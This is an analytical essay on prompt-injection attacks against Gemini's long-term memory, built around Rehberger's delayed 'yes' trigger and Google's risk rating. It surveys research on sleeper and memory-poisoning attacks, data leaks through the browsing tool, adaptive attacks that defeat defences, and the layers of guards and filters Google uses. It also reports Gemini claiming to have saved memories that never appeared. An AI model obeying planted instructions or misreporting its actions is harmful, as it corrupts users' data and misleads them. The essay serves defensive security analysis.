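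All these users type the same word, so Gemini can't use the word to tell them apart. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026), a paper on AI agents that operate web browsers, suggests a more practical test: flagging actions that give lasting access to a user's resources and whose details appear nowhere in the task the user set. For memory, the test would be whether the user's own messages contained the facts to be saved. The age, the nickname and the flat-earth belief came only from the document. The test would also block the save for the user who enjoyed the joke, but that user could ask Gemini to remember it.

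A user who types "no", which was also one of the trigger words, has refused the only offer they know about. A save after "no" would be unauthorized even if "yes" gave an assistant general permission to carry on. It would also weaken the claim that "yes" expressed a choice about saving, since both answers would lead to the same save. Either word would have that effect only because the attacker's instruction made it a trigger.

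The argument gives a less comfortable result when the user asks Gemini to remember a false claim from the document. MITRE describes a test in which researchers from the security firm Zenity emailed false bank details for a company to a user of Microsoft's Copilot assistant, so that Copilot would present them when the user asked about the company's account. Suppose a Gemini user finds such details in a summary and types "remember that". The user knows that Gemini will save the details and wants it to, so by the argument the save is authorized, even though the attacker may profit from it more than from a wrong age. The attacker has deceived the user about the bank details but not about what Gemini will do. Lawyers similarly distinguish deceiving somebody about what a document is from deceiving them about the reasons for signing it.

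This case also shows a drawback of defining the problem purely by where information comes from. *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, by Rajani, Garg and Rezk, gave the first formal account of what it means for a program to be free of confused deputy attacks. It related this to information-flow integrity, which concerns whether untrusted data can influence what should depend only on trusted data. A strict version of that standard would rule out Rehberger's save, because the facts came from the document. It would also rule out the save in this case, and every other request to remember a useful fact from a report somebody else wrote.

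Finally, Gemini might show a dialog with the exact sentence it is about to save, and the user might approve it. If the user has read the sentence, the argument gives no reason to call the save unauthorized, because the user has permitted Gemini to save a particular fact, which a bare "yes" does not do. But even this approval is limited as evidence of consent. *The Agent Clicks Approve* describes consent phishing, in which an attacker lures a signed-in person into pressing the approval button on a service's genuine consent screen. Even when the screen is accurate, the person can approve something they haven't understood.

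The paper is concerned with agents that press the button for the user. In its example, a web page contains a planted note, and an agent asked only to read approves access for an outside service and reports that it has removed an obstacle. If a user let such an agent operate Gemini, a click on the dialog would no longer show that a person had read it.

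## Google's low-risk rating, reason by reason

Google classed Rehberger's report as an abuse-related risk with low likelihood and low impact, according to Embrace The Red. The ticket left open whether the Gemini team would fix the problem anyway. Google explained the rating in a February 2025 statement to Ars Technica, reproduced in Slashdot's *New Hack Uses Prompt Injection To Corrupt Gemini's Long-Term Memory*. It considered the attack unlikely because an attacker would first have to trick the user, by phishing or other means, into summarizing a malicious document, and the user would then have to trigger the planted material. It considered the impact low because Gemini's memory "has limited impact on a user session". It added that the attack was "not a scalable, specific vector of abuse".

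### How Google arrives at "Low/Low"

Google's *What is an abuse risk?* defines an abuse risk as a product feature that can cause unexpected damage when somebody uses it in an unexpected way. A security vulnerability is a loophole that Google has to fix, whereas an abuse risk often comes with the feature itself, so Google may keep the feature and add protection against large-scale misuse. Google counts an abuse risk as significant only if the attack can scale up or affects privacy, and it excludes one-off abuse.

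Google's definition of an abuse risk covers Rehberger's attack, which used the memory feature as Google had built it, with the user present, and didn't break into anything. One Slashdot commenter thought Google had chosen the wrong category. To this reader, the attack breached the account's security because an untrusted document had changed data that should change only with the user's permission. The objection has some force, since most people would call it a security flaw if a stranger's letter could edit their address book.

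Under Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, a panel rates an attack's probability and impact as high, medium or low, and a three-by-three grid of those ratings sets the reward. A report rated high on both can earn up to $13,337, and one rated medium on both earns $1,337. Low on one and medium on the other earns $100 to $500. Low on both earns only "HoF Credit", a mention in Google's hall of fame. A medium rating on either scale would therefore have earned money, though the grid decides only the reward, not whether Google repairs the flaw.

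The panel considers what the attacker needs beforehand and how likely the victim is to discover the attack when it rates probability. It considers privacy violations, financial loss, other harm and the number of users at risk when it rates impact. Google's point about tricking the user therefore belongs under probability, and its points about memory and scale under impact.

### How hard the user is to trick

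Phishers usually ask people for something they should refuse to give, such as a password. In Rehberger's attack, the user only had to ask for a summary and answer the question at the end of it. Neither act would strike a careful person as a risk, because summarizing documents is one of the main uses of an assistant and answering its follow-up question is the most natural way to continue a chat.

The attacker's difficulty comes earlier, in getting somebody to receive the document, want a summary of it, and give it to Gemini instead of reading it. The security company Tenable likewise noted in *The Trifecta* (2025) that indirect injections typically require deceiving the user into having a malicious page summarized. It contrasted this with its own attack through a victim's search history, which required only a visit to a web page.

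Google could also argue that real attacks were rare. Andy Wen, who manages security products for Google Workspace, told Wired in August 2025 that real-world prompt injections were extremely rare, according to Engadget's *Researchers hacked Google Gemini to take control of a smart home*. The OECD record of Rehberger's attack classes it as a hazard rather than an incident because only researchers had carried it out. This is good evidence that an ordinary user was safe in 2025, but weaker evidence about later years, because attackers can become more active even if Gemini doesn't change. Google measured a rise of about a third in malicious injections the following winter.

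The strongest point in Google's favour is the notice that Gemini showed after each save, which linked to the page for deleting entries. Google's statement did not mention it. Under Google's rules, an attack's probability is lower if the victim might discover it, so the notice supports the low rating. The rules also put prompt injections in scope if they are "invisible to victims" and change the victim's account, and Rehberger's attack was not invisible. Rehberger credited Google for the notice in his reply, but he thought many users might ignore it. Nobody has published figures on how many do.

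### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a million people use Gemini for a year, and 100 of them ask it to summarize a document that contains this attack. Gemini prints the planted instruction and the closing question for half of them, which leaves 50 people. Thirty percent of those answer with a trigger word, which leaves 15. Gemini saves the facts in half of those cases, or 7.5 on average, and 70 percent of the victims miss or ignore the notice. About five people end up with a lasting false memory:

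1,000,000 × 0.0001 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.7 ≈ 5

All of these numbers are invented, but they illustrate which step matters most. The chance for an average user is about one in 190,000, which can fairly be called low. If everything after the summary request went perfectly for the attacker, with Gemini always obeying, every user typing a trigger word and nobody noticing, the total would rise from about 5 to 100, a factor of 19.

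The chance of summarizing a poisoned document can rise much further. Suppose an attacker knows that a particular person usually has Gemini summarize contracts, and sends that person a poisoned one. If the chance of a summary request is one half and the later steps are as likely as before, the chance of a lasting false memory is 0.5 × 0.0525, or about 2.6 percent, roughly 5,000 times the average user's risk.

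Google's low likelihood rating therefore depends mainly on how few people give Gemini such a document. Google's statement stressed that the attack relies on tricking the user, but the people who do upload the document are not especially hard to trick. Rehberger's remark that memory manipulation is a significant risk "even if infrequent" fits this, because a rating averaged over all users is a poor measure of the risk to a targeted person.

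One very small factor is also enough to make the whole product small. If Gemini saved the facts only once in 1,000 attempts, the targeted person's risk would fall to about one in 19,000, whatever the attacker did about delivery.

### What a false memory can do

Google measured the effect of memory on "a user session", which seems odd for a feature that carries information from one session to the next. A false entry that slightly distorts each chat can affect hundreds of chats before the user finds it. Rehberger compared the problem to memory corruption in ordinary computers, which programmers regard as serious. In the reply that Slashdot reproduces, he said the assistant might withhold certain information, avoid certain subjects or misinform the user.

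His own example was deliberately silly, and a false memory that the user believes in a flat earth would harm few people. Another commenter on the same page suggested that the false age could be more serious, because Gemini might give medical advice that is correct for a 102-year-old but wrong for the user. If the user checked the advice against another source, it might well look right, because the source wouldn't mention that Gemini had assumed the wrong age.

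Still, a false memory can hurt someone only if the user asks a question to which it is relevant, Gemini uses it, and the user acts on the answer without noticing the error. Rehberger showed only that Gemini would repeat the planted age when he asked for it. Google was entitled to rate the demonstration as it stood, and a low impact rating seems reasonable for absurd personal details.

Tenable's work in the spring of 2025 makes the general claim about memory harder to defend, because it showed that saved information was also worth stealing. Tenable's *Gemini Browsing Tool* describes an injection that made Gemini put the user's saved information into a web address on the attacker's server and open it. The request delivered the data, and Gemini didn't ask for confirmation. Google had already blocked leaks through images and ordinary links, but not through the browsing tool. Gemini refused when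 Tenable's researchers first asked for this in plain words. Its "Show thinking" display revealed how it phrased its calls to the browsing tool, and a request in that form succeeded.

Tenable reported the flaw on 16 April 2025, about two months after Google's statement to Ars Technica. Google classed it as an abuse risk the next day, as it had Rehberger's report. In June it rated the flaw's severity S2, paid a bounty and fixed it. Google's grid offers no money for a report rated low on both scales, so Google presumably rated this one higher on at least one of them. The "abuse risk" label therefore didn't by itself require a low rating for Rehberger's report. The likeliest difference between the two reports is privacy, which Google's rules name as a reason for a higher impact rating.

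A second leak used a delayed trigger. In Tenable's *Gemini Search Personalization Model* (2025), a malicious web page secretly added searches to the victim's Google history, which Gemini later read to personalize its answers. The searches contained an instruction to wait until the user typed a common greeting and then show a link containing the user's saved information. The user still had to click the link. Google paid a bounty within a week and finished withdrawing the vulnerable model in late July.

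Both attacks read memory but did not write to it, so they don't prove that a planted fact does harm. The browsing tool was, however, one of the new ways to get data out of Gemini that Rehberger warned about in 2024. An attacker might have used it with a standing instruction planted in memory to leak data in every new chat, as Rehberger had done with ChatGPT. Nobody demonstrated this combination on Gemini, and Google has closed the route that Tenable used.

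### What would make the attack scale

Google's remark about scale is more convincing for a document sent to one person than for one posted publicly. Nothing in Rehberger's document was specific to its victim, so the same file with the same trigger words would have worked on anybody whose Gemini behaved as his did. An attacker could have put it on a website as a free report and waited. Reaching each additional user would have taken almost no effort, though the attacker could not have controlled who asked Gemini for a summary.

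The attack would be easier still if the user didn't have to upload anything. In its later study, SafeBreach planted instructions in notifications from messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Slack, which Gemini read when a user asked it for new messages. The researchers got Gemini to save a false name in long-term memory after the user said "yes" to what sounded like a harmless question. Voice assistants suit this attack because Gemini opens the microphone after asking a question, which puts some pressure on the user to reply. The memory applied to the user's whole account, so an attack on a phone could also affect Gemini on a computer or a smart speaker.

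SafeBreach thought an attacker could reach millions of people through notifications without knowing anything about them. It was describing faked messages from a victim's contacts, but the memory attack used the same route. SafeBreach reported its findings in August 2025, and Google confirmed in November that an improved filter had stopped the attacks. For a time, attackers could therefore use notifications to reach Gemini's memory at scale, though perhaps not when Google wrote its statement.

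Attackers also need a reason to repeat an attack thousands of times. Nobody profits from making an assistant falsely remember that a user is 102 years old, but plenty of companies would like an assistant to recommend them. Microsoft (2026) reported in February that companies were hiding instructions in "Summarize with AI" buttons on web pages. Clicking one opens an assistant with a pre-filled prompt that asks it to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. Microsoft found more than 50 different prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries, and anybody could get free tools for making them.

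These buttons don't use a document or a delayed trigger, and Microsoft describes attempts, so it is unclear how many succeeded. But they provide a specific use for a corrupted memory and an easy way to spread it, both of which Google found missing from Rehberger's attack. Of Google's three reasons, the claim that the attack did not scale has held up least well.

### Why an open window rates higher than a false memory

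The study by Nassi and colleagues covers 14 scenarios against Gemini on the web, Gemini on phones and Google Assistant. Many used a delayed trigger, as the window and boiler attacks did. Other outcomes included streaming the user's video through Zoom and sending email subject lines to an attacker. The team took the false memories from Rehberger and inferred a self-spreading worm from its own email attack, rather than running new experiments for these scenarios.

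The team rated each threat with a method adapted from ISO/SAE 21434, a standard for cybersecurity in cars. Impact is the worst of four scores, for financial, operational, safety and privacy damage. A loss under $100 is minor, for example, and one over $10,000 is critical. Likelihood is the average of six scores from 0 to 3, covering the attacker's equipment, expertise, opportunity, knowledge of the target, preparation time and need for the user's cooperation. A grid then combines impact and likelihood, much as Google's does.

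| Threat | Impact | Likelihood | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| False facts in memory | Negligible | Very likely | Low |
| Deleting a calendar event | Minor | Very likely | Medium |
| Switching on a boiler | Moderate | Very likely | High |
| Stealing a list of meetings | Severe | Very likely | Very high |
| Opening a window | Critical | Very likely | Critical |
| Stealing emails | Critical | Very likely | Critical |

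The team reports that 73 percent of the threats were High to Critical, but the ratings listed in the paper give 10 out of 14, or 71 percent. The team ran the Zoom attack through both a calendar invitation and an email, and counting it twice would give 11 out of 15, or 73 percent. The difference is too small to affect the argument.

The team and Google both rated the memory attack as low risk but disagreed completely about its likelihood, because they were measuring different things. For a typical attack in the paper, the six scores are 3, 2, 3, 2, 3 and 2, which average 2.5, and anything from 2.4 upwards counts as very likely. These scores describe how easily an attacker can make an attempt, not how often Gemini obeys or whether the victim notices. Google's rules do include the chance that the victim discovers the attack. "Very likely" in the paper therefore doesn't mean that a typical user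 is likely to become a victim.

The memory attack's average is also close to the cutoff for "very likely". In the paper, attacks score 2 if they start with a frequent request, such as asking about today's meetings, and 1 if they need a rarer one, such as asking for recent documents. Uploading a file for a summary seems closer to the rarer kind. Changing the 2 to a 1 would lower the average to 2.33 and the rating to "likely".

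The impact rating is even less settled. The paper's text describes the effect of false memories on the user's state of mind as minor, but its summary of ratings lists it as negligible. Under the team's own grid, a minor impact would raise the risk from low to medium, the same rating as deleting a calendar event. Calendar deletion seems the better comparison, since a user who notices the problem can fairly easily restore a meeting or delete a false memory.

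There are good reasons to rate an attack on a window or a mailbox as more serious than both. An attacker who receives an email keeps it, whatever the user does afterwards. A burglar can climb through an open window before the owner knows it is open. These harms follow directly from the tool call, while a false memory does nothing until the user asks a question that it affects, and the user can delete it in the meantime.

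But the team counted what a burglar might do after the window attack, while for the memory attack it counted only the psychological effect of reading something false, not what the user might do after believing it. Suppose a planted entry held the wrong bank details for a supplier, and the user sent $5,000 to that account. On the paper's scale, the financial impact would be severe and the risk very high. Nobody has shown this with Gemini, which might refuse to save such an entry, and the user might check the number. Still, the low rating reflects the particular facts Rehberger planted more than the memory feature itself.

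Google responded much more firmly to the larger study than to Rehberger. It asked the team for 90 days to develop defences and met them on 6 March 2025. In June it gave a statement for the paper describing a "high-priority effort" that included new confirmation steps and better filters. The statement also called the attacks "theoretical", although the team had recorded them on video. Google didn't publish a probability or an impact for the attacks, so a risk rating can't be inferred from its urgency. The number of attacks and the coming publicity may have influenced its response, as well as the danger to homes and mailboxes.

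Google has since replaced the rules under which it rated Rehberger's report. In October 2025, Kotsovinos and Flynn announced in *How we're securing the AI frontier* that AI problems had moved from the abuse programme to a new one with a single set of rewards for abuse and security. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, the new programme covers attacks that persistently manipulate a victim's AI environment. Its top reward, $20,000, is for attacks that modify a victim's account or data in a flagship product such as Gemini. *Google's AI Vulnerability Reward Program (AI VRP)*, by Google employees Kotheimer and Di Bartolo, lists data theft and "rogue actions" caused by indirect prompt injection among the programme's main concerns. An attack in which a stranger's document makes Gemini write to saved information appears to fit these descriptions,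 though a panel could still rate it lower because it needs the user's help.

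## Whether guards that act when the document is read can stop a delayed instruction

Google's rule on sensitive tools is a reading-time guard, meaning that it acts in the turn in which the assistant reads untrusted content. Rehberger got round it by delaying the tool call by one turn. This worked because the rule acts only in the reading turn, so any assistant with the same rule would have the same weakness.

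### The argument against blocking tools for one turn

The argument has four premises:

1. The guard blocks sensitive tools in a turn only if untrusted content arrives in that turn.
2. A planted instruction stays in the context after the turn in which it arrived.
3. In some later turn of the same chat, nothing untrusted arrives.
4. In that later turn, the model follows the planted instruction and makes the call.

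Premises 1 and 3 alone imply that the guard allows sensitive calls in the later turn. Premises 2 and 4 explain why one of those calls may be the attacker's.

Premise 1 is the rule as Rehberger inferred it. Premise 2 describes how chats normally work, though software may drop the oldest text from a very long one. Premise 3 is almost always true, since a user who types "yes" adds only that word. Only premise 4 is about the model's behaviour, and it can easily fail because the model may ignore or misread the planted instruction. The argument therefore shows that the guard doesn't stop the attack, but not that the attack usually works.

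The rule can be written as a condition on turn t. Let U(t) be 1 if untrusted content arrives in turn t, and 0 if it doesn't. Under the one-turn rule, sensitive tools are available in turn t if

U(t) = 0.

Under a wider rule, they are available only if no turn so far has brought in untrusted content:

U(1) = U(2) = … = U(t) = 0.

The two rules give different answers in the second turn of Rehberger's conversation:

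| Turn | What the user does | U(t) | One-turn rule | Wider rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Uploads the document and asks for a summary | 1 | Blocks the memory tool | Blocks the memory tool |
| 2 | Types "yes" | 0 | Allows the memory tool | Blocks the memory tool |

If the user had instead typed "remember that I'm vegetarian" in turn 2, the table would be the same, because both rules depend only on U and not on who wanted the save. The one-turn rule would allow both the user's request and the attacker's, and the wider rule would block both.

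The wider rule blocks sensitive tools more often as a chat grows. Suppose, with invented numbers, that untrusted content arrives in one turn in ten, at random. The one-turn rule then blocks the tools in 10 percent of turns. Under the wider rule, the tools are still available in turn t with probability 0.9^t, which is about 35 percent by turn 10. Over a ten-turn chat, they are blocked in 41 percent of turns on average. Starting a new chat restores the tools without carrying over the planted instruction, but people who use an assistant to work through their email would have to do this constantly.

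Blocking the tools for a fixed number of turns after a document arrives is a compromise that fails for the same reason, since the planted instruction can wait one turn longer. Each extra turn does make the attack harder, because the user has to stay in the chat.

The one-turn rule also fits badly with how the model receives text. In turn 2, the model gets the document and the summary again, along with the word "yes". Turn 2 is dangerous because the attacker's text is present, but U(t) records only whether that text has just arrived.

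A guard that searched the context for uploaded files would be better, but it could still fail. Gemini had printed the planted instruction in its own reply, so by turn 2 there was a copy outside anything labelled as a stranger's file. The wider rule avoids this problem because U(1) remains 1 whatever later happens to the text.

### Filters work differently

All of this applies to guards that withhold tools for a limited time. A filter that removes the planted instruction from the document makes premise 2 false. Nothing is left in the context for "yes" to trigger, and it doesn't matter how long the attacker was prepared to wait. A filter fails only when it misses:

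P(false memory) = P(the filter misses) × P(the attack then works)

If a filter missed one attack in 100, and half of the missed attacks worked, each poisoned document would have a 0.5 percent chance of succeeding. Delaying the instruction by a turn doesn't by itself improve the attacker's odds of getting past the filter.

A filter on incoming content examines the document when it arrives. If it misses the instruction, the delay matters, because the only new text in the next turn is the user's harmless reply. Li and colleagues write that in delayed attacks generally, the request that sets off the harm contains nothing hostile, so defences that inspect what comes in with each request may not detect the attack. They add that the harm is then difficult to trace back to its source.

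A delayed instruction may also be harder to recognise. Rehberger's document asked for certain words in a summary and mentioned a save that would happen later, if at all. A classifier trained mainly on attacks that demand immediate action might rate such a text as less suspicious. This is a guess, but if it is right, a developer could correct the weakness by adding delayed attacks to the training data.

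### Google's layers in 2025 and 2026

In June 2025, four months after Rehberger's post, Google described the defences it had built around Gemini. Three of them act on untrusted text when Gemini reads it.

Content classifiers are separate machine-learning models that look for malicious instructions in material such as emails and files. Google trained them on a catalogue of real attacks, some reported by outside researchers it had paid. It was still rolling them out when it published the post. Depending on how much of the material the classifiers flag, Gemini refuses to answer, answers without the unsafe part, or answers as usual. In Rehberger's case, a classifier that caught the instruction would have ended the attack in the first turn, because Gemini would have either declined the summary or summarized the Einstein text without its opening lines.

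Model hardening trains Gemini itself on attacks so that it learns to ignore instructions inside data. Google said this had significantly improved the Gemini 2.5 models. The training removes nothing from the context, so it works against premise 4 rather than premise 2.

Google also surrounds the untrusted text with reminders to do what the user asked and ignore hostile instructions, a technique it calls "security thought reinforcement". The reminders seem well suited to an attack that acts at once, when the user has asked for a summary and the document contains a different instruction. They are less obviously useful in the next turn, when the user types "yes". The attacker has already told the model what "yes" means, so a model trying to do what the user wants could still save the false facts. Google didn't say whether it repeats the reminders in later turns.

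The other layers of defence in the post act after Gemini has read the document. Gemini removes suspicious links and external images from its answers, asks for confirmation before some risky actions, and notifies users when a defence has stopped an attack. The list doesn't include a rule that withholds tools for a turn.

A second Google account, *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, April 2026), mainly describes a cycle for updating defenses. Human testers, automated attack programs, paid outside researchers and public reports supply new attacks to one catalogue. Google reproduces each attack and generates variants of it with a tool called Simula, then uses the variants to retrain the classifiers, rewrite the instructions given to defensive language models, and harden Gemini. In urgent cases, Google can change a configuration file, for example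 to block a particular pattern of text, which is faster than retraining a model.

Gavish lists "tool chaining" policies among these fast, fixed defences. The name suggests rules about which tool calls may follow which others, so the policies may have developed from the rule that Rehberger encountered. Gavish doesn't say whether they take earlier turns into account, which would determine whether they stop a delayed call.

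Google measures each improvement by simulating attacks on Workspace apps with the defence on and then off. Gavish reports that hardening has reduced the success rate of attacks but gives no figures, so outsiders can't tell how often attacks still succeed. He also writes that indirect prompt injection is "not the kind of technical problem you 'solve' and move on".

Several layers of defense are better than one, but the gain depends on whether they miss the same attacks. If three layers each missed 30 percent of attacks independently, only 2.7 percent would get past all three. But Google's classifiers, defensive instructions and model hardening all draw on the same catalogue of attacks and variants of them. A text unlike anything in the catalogue might therefore pass all three, and the combined miss rate could be much closer to 30 percent than to 2.7 percent.

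### Attackers who adjust to the defence

In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), Shi, Lin and colleagues at Google DeepMind had already warned against trusting tests with a fixed list of attacks. They found that many defences did well on their fixed list but failed against adaptive attacks, in which the attacker makes small changes to get past the defence. They concluded that training a model on attacks makes it harder to fool without noticeably harming its other abilities, but isn't enough alone. They also found that models that follow instructions better are in some cases easier to attack.

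In the scenario that Shi and colleagues describe in most detail, the user asks for a summary of recent emails, and one of the emails makes the model send private data to the attacker. They describe the attack as taking several turns because the emails enter the context one step after the user's request, but the user doesn't have to send another message. Hardening a model against this attack probably also helps against delayed instructions, since in both cases the model has to disregard commands in data, but this scenario doesn't measure that effect.

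In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), a team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences with adaptive attacks, choosing for each the method they thought most likely to break it. Their attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the defences, although the original evaluations had found rates near zero for the majority.

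Two of the 12 defences resemble Google's reminders. Spotlighting uses markers to separate trusted from untrusted text, and the other defence repeats the user's request after the untrusted text to keep the model on that task. With the benchmark's stock attacks, Nasr and colleagues measured success rates as low as 1 percent. An automated search that rewrote the attack after each failure raised this to more than 95 percent for both defences. Human contestants also beat both, hundreds of times in total.

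These figures are a worst case. The team assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power because it wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all. It also tested each defence in isolation, whereas Google uses several together. Still, later work also suggests that injection defences can be broken. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), a November paper on web-browsing agents, cites another group that bypassed all eight of the injection defences it examined, as well as attack texts that evade detectors reading a model's internal state.

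Attackers also may no longer need skill. In *Learning to Inject*, Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026) trained a small language model to write attacks by trial and error, with up to 260 attempts for each combination of a user's task and an attacker's goal. Most early attempts fail outright, which gives the model little to learn from, so a second model judged which of two failures had come closer to succeeding. Over 949 cases, the method succeeded 58 percent of the time against Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 23.6 percent for the best of six handwritten attacks. Against OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, it succeeded about 11 percent of the time, compared with under 2 percent for handwritten attacks.

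Google said it had hardened the Gemini 2.5 generation. Chen and colleagues attacked it on a test bench without the classifiers in Google's own products, and the model is now old, so the 58 percent result is weak evidence of how likely an attack is to fool the Gemini app today. Their method requires the attacker to be able to try again and to find out whether the last attempt worked. Someone attacking Gemini's saved information could do both on their own account, by uploading a document and then checking the list of saved facts. What matters for a filter is therefore how long a persistent attacker takes to find a text it misses, which can't be determined from its miss rate on known attacks.

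### A benchmark for instructions that wait

Li and colleagues built a benchmark of sleeper attacks to measure how much delay helps an attacker. They ran its 1,896 simulated cases on seven language models. The harms include unauthorized payments, account takeovers and leaks of private data. A program checks each run against fixed conditions, such as whether the agent sent the right private value to the attacker's address. The attack success rate is the share of runs that meet all the conditions.

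In one group of cases the attacker plants an instruction, as Rehberger did. Each case comes in several versions. The instruction may ask for action at once, wait in the context of the same chat, or wait in the agent's memory:

| Model | Acts at once (%) | Waits in the chat (%) | Waits in memory (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 24.1 | 37.7 | 80.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2 | 9.3 | 25.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 17.9 | 74.1 | 21.6 |
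| Qwen3.5-Plus | 3.1 | 13.0 | 35.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.1 | 42.0 | 25.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.7 | 0.0 | 35.2 |
| Qwen3.5-Flash | 3.7 | 13.0 | 3.7 |
| Mean | 8.8 | 27.0 | 32.4 |

On average, waiting in the chat roughly tripled the attacker's success rate. DeepSeek-R1 and Llama account for much of this increase. Without them, the average for instructions waiting in the chat falls from 27.0 to 14.6 percent, still above the 8.2 percent for immediate attacks on the same five models.

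GPT-5.4 showed the opposite pattern. Immediate instructions worked on it in 3.7 percent of cases (6 of 162), and instructions waiting in the chat never worked. So a delay doesn't automatically help the attacker, and premise 4 can fail completely for a particular model. But 35.2 percent of the memory attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded.

The comparison changes the wording of the attack as well as its timing. The immediate attack is worded as a check that the agent must complete first, while the version that waits in the chat is worded as an unfinished task from the user. Li and colleagues also used a development model to refine their templates for delayed attacks before the test. Some of the increase may come from more convincing wording.

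The low rate for immediate attacks wasn't caused by a guard either. The benchmark deliberately leaves out the access controls of particular services, so the agents could use sensitive tools in the same turn in which they read the attacker's text. If a rule like Google's had been in place and had held, the immediate attacks would all have failed, while the attacks that waited in the chat would have been unaffected.

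The memory figures need the opposite correction. In those cases the attacker's text tells the agent to write to its memory in the same turn, and 84 percent of runs got as far as the write. Google's one-turn rule should block that step. In Rehberger's attack, an instruction waited in the chat and then caused a write to memory. The chat column is therefore the closer match, although none of the cases reproduces the attack itself.

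The choice of trigger makes a large difference. In the main test, the trigger was the agent's use of a particular tool. In a smaller test, with 50 cases per trigger condition, Li and colleagues instead used something in the user's wording, such as a deadline, a sign of stress or a place name. On the two Qwen models, the success rate rose from 12 percent to between 64 and 88 percent. Rehberger's trigger, "yes", was also part of the user's wording, so the averages in the table may understate how well his kind of trigger works, at least on those models.

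The benchmark also gives some idea of how long planted text remains dangerous. In this test the attacker planted a false fact, not an instruction, and the researchers inserted harmless turns before the request that would make the agent use that fact. On Qwen3.5-Plus, attacks through the chat context succeeded 62.7 percent of the time at the shortest distance and 40.7 percent at 20 turns. A guard that blocked tools for three or four turns would expire long before the text lost its effect.

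Starting a new chat clears the chat context but not memory. Among the planted instructions that Qwen3.5-Plus had written to memory, 41.0 percent succeeded in the original session. After the researchers retried the failures in a new session, the total reached 85.6 percent. The wider rule described earlier would need to treat such a memory as untrusted content whenever a new chat loaded it, because otherwise U would start again at 0 with the attacker's text already in the context.

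### What the benchmark's defences achieved

Li and colleagues tested three defences on four of the seven models, using 450 cases per model that covered all their types of delayed attack. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded in 31.8 percent of cases. General instructions to treat tool results and memories with caution reduced this to 21.4 percent. A second model that examined each tool result and attached a warning to suspicious ones reduced it to 19.8 percent. The most effective defence was a monitor that examined tool results and blocked any proposed write to the agent's memory or stored skills that it judged unsafe, which reduced the rate to 16.4 percent.

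Even the best defence stopped only about half of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. The monitor that also checked writes did better than the one that only read incoming text, but they used different guard models, so the 3.4-point gap can't be attributed to the write check alone. On Qwen3.5-Flash the order was reversed, with 9.8 percent for the warnings and 11.3 percent for the monitor.

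The warnings are also weaker than Google's classifiers are meant to be, because they left the suspicious text in the context with a label attached, whereas a filter would have removed it. The attacks didn't adapt to any of the defences, so a determined attacker might do better than these figures show. This part of the study did not include GPT-5.4 or the two Gemini models.

None of the figures is a success rate for the Gemini app. The researchers accessed the models through programming interfaces and wrote their own agent instructions, which told the agent to complete tasks without asking the user about details. Another language model simulated the tool results. The benchmark also lacks the protections in Google's product, which include classifiers, tool restrictions, confirmations and a visible notice when Gemini saves something. The simulated tools probably matter less than these missing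 protections, because the attack also worked in about 40 percent of 150 tasks in OpenCode, a real agent framework with working file, database and web tools.

### When the save doesn't wait

*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) measured how large that difference can be. In the attack it calls sleeper memory poisoning, a document makes the assistant save a false memory immediately, and only the harm is delayed. Rehberger delayed the save as well. In the terms used above, the save in sleeper memory poisoning happens in turn 1, while U(1) = 1, so a working one-turn rule would block it.

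Without such a rule, the models saved false memories readily. The researchers tested 700 pairs, each made up of a document and an attacker's goal, using the same attack text, which they had developed on other models. When the goal concerned the user's preferences, beliefs or personal details, the attack worked on GPT-5.5 in 99.8 percent of cases, on Gemini 3.1 Pro in 88.6 percent and on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 64.2 percent. Memories meant to make an agent act later, for instance by sending files to the attacker, were harder to plant, and Claude saved only 6.5 percent of them.

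Pulipaka and colleagues then tested models in reconstructions of different companies' set-ups, based partly on leaked prompts. The set-ups differ in how they present documents to the model, in their memory tools and in their standing instructions. GPT-5.5 saved 97 percent of a sample of 100 false memories in the reconstructed ChatGPT set-up, but only 1 percent in the Gemini one. Gemini 3.1 Pro saved 80 percent in its own set-up and 98 percent in ChatGPT's. Because the differences are this large, a rate measured on a bare model can't be carried over to a product, in either direction.

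Four defences written into the prompt each reduced the attack's success rate on Gemini 3.1 Pro from 88.6 percent to zero. They included explicit orders not to save anything a document requests, and markers around untrusted text with a reminder. An attack adjusted to the defences raised the rate only to 0.2 percent, in one case. This is the best evidence that reminders like Google's can work on a recent Gemini model.

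The zeros are less reliable than they look, because the researchers tuned their attack on a smaller model from another company and never on Gemini. On Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, one of the same four defences cut the rate from 95.0 to 6.2 percent, but the tuned attack raised it to 64.6 percent. An attacker could also raise the rate without an elaborate search, by moving the attack text. With markers and a reminder in place, Kimi saved 3 percent of false memories when the text was at the very end of the document and 61 percent when it was a little way in from the beginning.

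The researchers compared 20 versions of the attack text. Open requests to save something succeeded more than 90 percent of the time on GPT-5.4 and Kimi, while hints and passing remarks almost always failed. This is encouraging for filters, because if an attack has to be explicit to work, it should also be easier to spot. A language model that scanned documents for planted text located it with a score above 0.96 out of 1. The comparison didn't include an attack that waits for a "yes", which may not need to be as explicit in the document.

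Pulipaka and colleagues took 25 attacks that had already worked in their own set-up and tried them on the live Gemini website with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Sixteen worked: 10 of the 13 that aimed at preferences or beliefs and 6 of the 12 that aimed at later actions. In some of the other runs, Gemini replied that it couldn't form memories, although the feature was on. In others, it replied that it had saved a memory, but none appeared.

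This is hard to reconcile with a one-turn rule on the memory tool. If the rule Rehberger described had still applied in 2026 and software had enforced it, no document should have led to a save in the same turn. Google may have dropped the rule or relaxed it for memory when it expanded the feature. Or the restriction may always have been behavior the model learned in training, which the right wording can overcome.

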